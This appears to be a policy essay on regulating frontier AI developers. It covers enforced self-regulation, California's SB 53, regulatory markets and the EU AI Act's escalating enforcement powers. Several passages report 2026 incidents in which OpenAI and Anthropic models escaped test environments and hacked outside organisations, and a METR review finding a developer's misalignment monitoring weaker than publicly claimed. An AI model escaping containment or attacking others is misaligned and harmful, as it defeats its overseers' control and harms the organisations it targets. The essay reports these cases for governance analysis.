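Ayres and Braithwaite also list weaknesses of this approach (pp. 120-127). The agency has many more rules to approve. Mine safety officials needed a couple of working days to approve most plans, but up to thirty for an innovative one. Companies will also try to write loopholes into their rules. To counter this, Ayres and Braithwaite would have the legislature set minimum standards and would impose strict default rules on firms that fail to write their own. They would also exclude some matters from negotiation, such as the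 maximum level of coal dust in a mine.

The hardest problem is keeping the compliance group independent of the company that pays it. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend that only the chief executive be able to overrule the group, and only in writing. Drug companies that did this benefited because their chief executives were cautious, having little to gain by risking customers' lives for one batch of a product (p. 126). This safeguard may be weaker at an AI company, where delaying a major new model could cost far more than destroying a batch of drugs.

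In *Leashes, Not Guardrails*, Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum (2025) recommend management-based regulation for AI. This is a related but looser model, in which the law requires firms to identify their own risks, plan how to control them and keep checking that the plan works. Coglianese and Crum argue that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed rules, which they compare to guardrails on a road. They compare management-based regulation to a leash, which lets a dog explore while its owner keeps hold of it.

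Enforced self-regulation is a strict form of management-based regulation, because an agency must approve the firm's plan. Where the law requires only a plan, a firm may be able to comply with paperwork alone. Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that management-based regulation protects people only if someone oversees firms closely. For AI, this requires officials who can tell a good safety plan from a bad one, which takes much of the same technical knowledge as writing detailed rules.

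### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), which became law on 29 September 2025, applies part of this approach to AI. Large frontier developers must write and publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must follow it. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

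No public body approves the framework, which is the main difference from enforced self-regulation. The state can act if a developer leaves out something the law requires it to cover, but no agency can reject a framework because its safeguards are too weak. The closest parallel in the 1992 book is a set of American rules on oil spills (p. 117). Companies that handled oil wrote their own prevention plans, and the Environmental Protection Agency reviewed a plan only after a spill. A company that departed from its plan risked a penalty of $5,000 a day, even though no official had approved the plan. A professional engineer did have to certify each plan, an independent check that has no equivalent in SB 53.

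Without an approval step, developers have a reason to write vague frameworks, because a specific promise is easier to break. Ziosi treats the level of detail in the frameworks as one of the main choices California still faces. The same report defends the general approach by arguing that companies hold much of the technical expertise and that experience with the law will give governments better evidence for later rules.

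One advantage of penalizing firms for breaking a framework is that the state doesn't have to wait for a disaster. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a similar case in which Chrysler sold cars that differed from the specifications in its emissions certificate (p. 117). A federal court upheld the penalties even though Chrysler argued that the cars' emissions were still within the legal limits.

New York and Illinois have since passed laws similar to California's SB 53, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI's systems, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake.

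### What outside groups can see and do

Tripartism would let an outside group see everything the regulator sees. Under SB 53, anyone can read a developer's published framework, but the public learns less about models that a company uses only internally. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments made the risk assessments for those models confidential, and summaries go only to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

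Some groups get more information by agreement with the companies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. For a review published in March (METR, 2026), Anthropic supplied an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

In October 2026 METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the report's methods would detect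 a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR believed the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The October review shows why access to confidential information matters, since readers of the public version could not have reached that last conclusion. But METR had access only because Anthropic allowed it. Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and any of them could decline next time. A reviewer that depends on companies' goodwill has a reason to go easy on them, although METR did not do so in October. Other groups cannot easily challenge its judgement without seeing the same evidence, so the competition that Ayres and Braithwaite rely on is missing. Publishing everything would be risky too, because details of a model's weaknesses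 could help attackers.

METR also has some influence over what companies publish. Anthropic sent it a revised version of the sabotage report in March, and METR expected the public version to change accordingly. Tripartism would go further and give outside groups a seat in the negotiations between regulator and company. SB 53 doesn't give METR or any other outside group the right to attend if California officials meet Anthropic to discuss a safety problem.

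The biggest difference is in who can enforce the law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the state's Attorney General brings the civil actions, and the law gives outside groups no right to seek penalties themselves. If METR concluded that Anthropic had broken its own framework, METR could inform the Attorney General and publish its findings but could not sue under SB 53. Under tripartism, a group could bring the case itself if the Attorney General declined to.

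SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers to the Attorney General, whereas enforced self-regulation would make it a crime for the head of compliance to stay silent. A draft that Stanford Law School (2025) analysed in August would also have required independent audits, but the final law does not. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that, a year later, Governor Gavin Newsom had signed several bills relating to chatbots and independent audits.

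### Private regulators for hire

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose giving the job of regulation to private companies. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, but that leaving the rules to industry gives important choices about values to people whom voters cannot hold to account.

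In their model, the government decides what regulation should achieve and private regulators work out how to achieve it. A government might decide, for example, that AI hiring tools must not discriminate. A private regulator would apply for a licence by showing that its methods achieve this. Employers that use AI in hiring would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which could set rules, monitor the employers and penalise violations. The government would audit the regulators' results and set rules to keep competition between them honest.

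Hadfield and Clark say their model, the regulatory market, goes further towards effective regulation than enforced self-regulation or management-based regulation. Under enforced self-regulation, the firm writes the rules and employs the inspectors, so the agency must know enough to judge both. In a regulatory market, an independent company takes over the rule-writing and inspection, and the government concentrates on results. Competition should also encourage private regulators to invest in better tools, such as software that automatically samples a bank's transactions. Hadfield and Clark think such tools are essential and that the public sector is unlikely to build them.

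Firms may choose the most lenient regulator. A firm that can switch regulators may not need to spend anything extra to capture one, because the fee it already pays gives it influence. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so losing one as a customer could ruin a private regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on government licensing and audits to prevent this. That approach works best when failures are frequent enough to count, as with fraudulent bank transactions or accidents involving self-driving cars. It works less well for catastrophes that have never happened, because careful and careless regulators may both have perfect records until the first disaster. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not suit every situation.

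They also expect elected governments to represent the public by choosing the goals. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that this was enough, because voters can influence what a law says more easily than how officials carry it out, while companies have the staff and money to influence both (pp. 82-83). That argument for tripartism applies equally to a private regulator, and an outside group would need to see its files and negotiations too.

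## Escalating oversight of AI developers

Someone has to decide how to respond when an AI developer breaks the rules, whether inspectors work for the state or for a private regulator. A few writers have started from the enforcement pyramid or a later version of it. They agree that self-regulation needs something stronger above it, but they say little about how a regulator would move from one step to the next.

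### Pyramids proposed for AI

In *Regulatory Alternatives for AI* (2019), the Australian consultant Roger Clarke cites the pyramid from the 1992 book (p. 35) and ranks forms of regulation by formality, from market pressure through company and industry codes to statutes. He expects little from the codes because company directors must put the company's interests first, the worst suppliers ignore industry codes, and responsible suppliers become less committed under competitive pressure. He thinks statutes alone are slow to change and vulnerable to lobbying.

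Clarke prefers co-regulation, in which a legislature sets the principles and penalties, and a body that represents companies, users and the affected public negotiates a detailed code. If negotiations fail, the state can impose a code. He admits that effective examples are hard to find, and says that Australia's broadcasting and banking codes offer only "a veneer of regulation".

Clarke lists the powers an agency would need, including investigation, penalties and prosecution, but not the order in which to use them or what would trigger each one. He would also oblige the agency to use its powers, which is hard to reconcile with Ayres and Braithwaite's "benign big gun", a regulator that has severe sanctions but rarely uses them. His 2019 premise that many AI companies are small, unstable and short-lived does not fit today's frontier AI developers.

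In *'Moving Horizons'*, a report for the Observer Research Foundation in New Delhi, Saran, Nandi and Patil (2024) propose a sequence that starts with self-regulation. If that fails, industry and professional bodies step in, then government regulators, and the last step is to shut the system down. They take this from Braithwaite's later work on networked escalation, in which a weak regulator enlists stronger partners, and do not cite *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They use this approach because, they say, a few transnational companies control most of the computing power and data that AI requires.

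Saran and colleagues do not explain what counts as failure at each step, who could order a shutdown, or whether it would apply to a product, a model or a whole company. They also describe no penalties between ordinary government regulation and termination, which is the gap that Ayres and Braithwaite warned about.

*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) begins by criticising the EU AI Act, which sorts AI systems into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. Veve Fry argues that nobody may know what harms a new AI system could cause or how likely they are, and that the sorting then rests on officials' judgements about whose interests matter most.

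As one remedy, Fry recommends "smart regulation", a pyramid that adds third parties as enforcers. The state, the industry itself and outsiders such as trading partners, commercial institutions or campaign groups can put pressure on a company, separately or together. For a frontier AI developer, the outsiders might include insurers or the cloud companies that rent it computers, though Fry does not name any. Fry leaves the detailed design, including who would coordinate the enforcers, to future research. Unlike a regulator that relies on fixed risk categories, one that responds to conduct has the advantage that it can act without first calculating the probability of harm. But it may have to wait until a company has done something wrong.

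### The EU AI Act as a ladder

The EU AI Act contains a fuller set of steps than any of these proposals. The European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models through its AI Office, and has had the following powers since 2 August 2026:

| Power | Article | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue with the developer | 91–93 | Optional before the Commission requests information, access to a model or corrective measures |
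| Request for documents and information | 91 | The Commission needs them to assess compliance |
| Evaluation of the model | 92 | The information was insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
| Measures to comply with the law | 93 | Necessary and appropriate |
| Measures to reduce a systemic risk | 93 | An evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | 93 | Necessary and appropriate |
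| Fine | 101 | The developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

The Commission does not have to take these steps in order. It can skip the dialogue, and it can evaluate a model that may pose a systemic risk without first asking for documents. It must evaluate a model, however, before ordering the provider to reduce a systemic risk. Article 93 does not require an evaluation before the Commission orders a model withdrawn. But EU law requires any measure to be proportionate, so a court might well overturn a withdrawal if the Commission had not tried anything milder first.

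The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a developer's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any developer with a turnover above €500 million. Fines support the other steps rather than forming a separate one. According to an overview by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, the Commission can fine a developer for withholding documents, denying access to a model or ignoring a corrective measure, as well as for breaking the underlying rules.

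This arrangement resembles the enforcement pyramid because its responses range from conversation to removal from the market. Under Article 93, a developer can also use the dialogue to offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can then make them binding and close the matter, which combines forgiveness with a form of enforced self-regulation. The resemblance does not show that the drafters used the book, since EU competition law already combined information requests, binding commitments and fines.

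The Commission also treats developers differently according to how they behave. It has said that it will trust companies more if they follow an approved code of practice, and will focus on checking that they keep to it. This rewards cooperation, but a developer can sign a code and then break it. If the extra trust means fewer checks, such a developer may take longer to catch than one that never signed.

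### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose AI models took effect a year before the Commission could enforce them. According to the news site EUbusiness, the AI Office planned to spend that year helping developers comply. The Office was relying on persuasion that it could not yet back with enforcement, and it had limited success. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that an official found some smaller providers forthcoming but larger ones hesitant to share information, including the training data summaries the law already required.

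The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the Office's earlier approach as "very cooperative". In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he interprets the requests to mean that the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

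Two incidents from the summer became the first test of the law. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told reporters that companies should get their models under control. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the spokesman added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases".

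Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed the inquiries into both companies in October. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, repeats Euronews' account that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, the AI Office found these insufficient, and it then sent formal requests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

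The AI Office thus started near the bottom of the ladder and moved up when a milder step failed, as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. It is unknown whether this made the companies more careful. They may have volunteered documents because they feared the new powers, but two embarrassing incidents would have given them a reason to cooperate anyway.

### Repeated dealings and the race to be first

Frontier AI developers are in some ways well suited to tit-for-tat enforcement, because there are only a few of them and they release new models often, so regulators deal with the same companies repeatedly. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing a threshold of training compute, or of learning that it will. A company that deceives the AI Office about one model will soon have to deal with the office again about its next one.

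A race between developers weakens this effect. In Scholz's pollution game, a firm complies if 2d ≥ 1, where d is the weight it gives the next round. Suppose that evasion also lets an AI developer release its model first, and that being first is worth a further B million dollars. Evasion now fails to pay only if

2d ≥ 1 + B.

At Scholz's weight of 0.8 on the next round, any prize above $0.6m is enough to make the developer cheat. If the prize is above $1m, even a developer that cares equally about both rounds will cheat, because it gains more from cheating than it loses from the punishment.

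The regulator can respond by raising the penalty, but the AI Act caps fines. A hypothetical developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion would face a maximum fine of €600 million. If it could earn an extra €1 billion by skipping a set of safety tests and releasing its model early, it would still profit after paying the fine. The Commission could remove that profit by restricting the model, so this power matters even if the Commission rarely uses it.

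If a developer's first violation helps someone release a dangerous pathogen, neither punishment nor reform can undo the damage. The argument for escalation, which depends on repeated dealings between regulator and developer, is therefore much stronger for late paperwork, vague risk assessments and poor incident reports than for the irreversible harms that worry people most.

### Finding violations

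A regulator can only respond to cheating it finds out about. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

The Office has since gained other sources of information. It runs a complaint tool for the public, a channel for companies that build products on other developers' models, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers. A panel of independent scientists can also issue a formal alert about a dangerous model, after which the Office has two weeks to decide whether to act. Tripartism would give these outsiders the power to enforce the rules against a developer, but none of them has it. The Office also needs enough experts to follow up on the information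 it receives. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 staff work on AI safety.

The summer's incidents also show how escalation can discourage honesty. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed what had happened, but if disclosure leads to an investigation and a large fine, another developer may keep quiet about its next accident. A regulator could reduce this risk by punishing concealment much more harshly than the accident. An AI agent's escape does not necessarily mean the developer cheated, but it becomes a reason to escalate if the developer neglected its safeguards, hid the incident or failed to correct the problem.

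The AI Act may not cover these incidents, because it applies to models that a developer places on the EU market and exempts research and testing before that point. People familiar with the inquiries told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as failures of risk assessment, but some lawyers dispute this. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can use its escalating responses only after a model is on the market.

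### Regulating companies instead of models

One way to close that gap is to regulate the company as a whole, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment. Many AI laws apply to a model because of the computing power used to train it. The AI Act, for example, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate developers based on features of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research. They argue that computing power is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do, and that some risks arise from how a company operates, including how it protects its models from theft and uses them internally.

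Overseeing the company rather than individual models suits responsive regulation, because the regulator bases its response on how the company has behaved before. A developer may replace a model within months, but the company keeps its managers, habits and compliance record. Oversight of the company could also cover testing, where the summer's escapes happened.

The main weakness is that spending is also an imperfect measure of danger. A small company might copy a leading developer's methods cheaply, or remove the safeguards from a model someone else trained. A law could combine both tests, as SB 53 does by reserving its strictest duties for developers with high revenue and very large models. But a company just below the thresholds would escape those duties however badly it behaved.

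### Suspension and withdrawal

The power to withdraw a model looks like a benign big gun, but developers may doubt that the Commission would ever use it. Hospitals, banks and software companies may all depend on the same model, and withdrawing it would punish them along with its developer. The Commission would face the same difficulty as the broadcasting regulator that could not take a popular television station off the air.

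Milder versions of the sanction are more credible. The Commission could restrict one dangerous feature, or keep a new model off the market while customers continue to use the old one. Delaying a new model disrupts fewer people and removes the competitive advantage that tempts a developer to break the rules.

A regulator might also want a developer to suspend work before release. Suppose a company voluntarily pauses training after a model escapes from a test, then resumes once it has tightened its controls. This would show that stopping is technically possible, but not that a regulator could compel it.

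A company that pauses voluntarily chooses the timing and has no reason to go to court, but one ordered to pause might resist, especially if its rivals could keep working. The AI Act also gives the Commission no express power to stop a training run, because Article 93 concerns market access. To use suspension as a regular step, a regulator would need a clearer legal basis and a way to check that the company had stopped.

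### Open weights and foreign developers

Recall is possible only while the developer controls the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run the models. A recall order can stop the official downloads but cannot delete the copies people already have. For these models, the regulator has to make its most important decisions before release.

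The regulator would still have some influence after a developer released an open-source model. It could sanction the developer over its next model, or ask hosting platforms to stop distributing the current one. Smart regulation's third parties would be most useful here, although they could only slow the model's spread. The AI Act exempts many open-source models from most documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk, so the Commission can at least demand information about the most dangerous ones.

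Operating abroad only partly protects a developer from EU enforcement. The Act covers any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and most foreign developers must appoint a representative in the EU. Companies that want European customers therefore have a reason to cooperate, but a fine is much less of a threat to a company with no customers or assets in the EU. Countries with small markets also have less leverage over foreign developers. Saran and colleagues proposed networked escalation partly for this reason, but it would work only if the partners included a government with power over the developer.

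### Starting above the base

If a first failure could be catastrophic and a released model may be impossible to recall, a regulator might reasonably skip persuasion. Clarke similarly argues that AI should be regulated before it is deployed because its possible effects are so large. Saran and colleagues point to Covid-19 vaccines, which went through controlled and then population-scale tests before commercial use, even though the delay could lead to deaths.

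The AI Act already starts above the base of the pyramid in one respect, because it requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, even if the developers have never broken a rule. These duties are compatible with tit-for-tat enforcement, since a law can require dangerous-capability tests from everyone and still let the regulator begin with a conversation when a developer submits a poor test report. But a regulator that found a developer about to release a model without the tests would have good reason to block the release at once.

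Developers know more about their models than regulators do, and much of what the public learned about the summer's hacks came from the companies themselves. A regulator that starts higher for every violation, treating every developer as a suspect, may receive only the information developers are legally required to disclose. It would also have to decide which risks are severe enough to justify starting higher. Fry's criticism applies here too, because nobody can reliably calculate the probability of a harm that has never happened. The case for going straight to coercion is strongest where the possible harm is irreversible and the regulator can name the missing safeguard.
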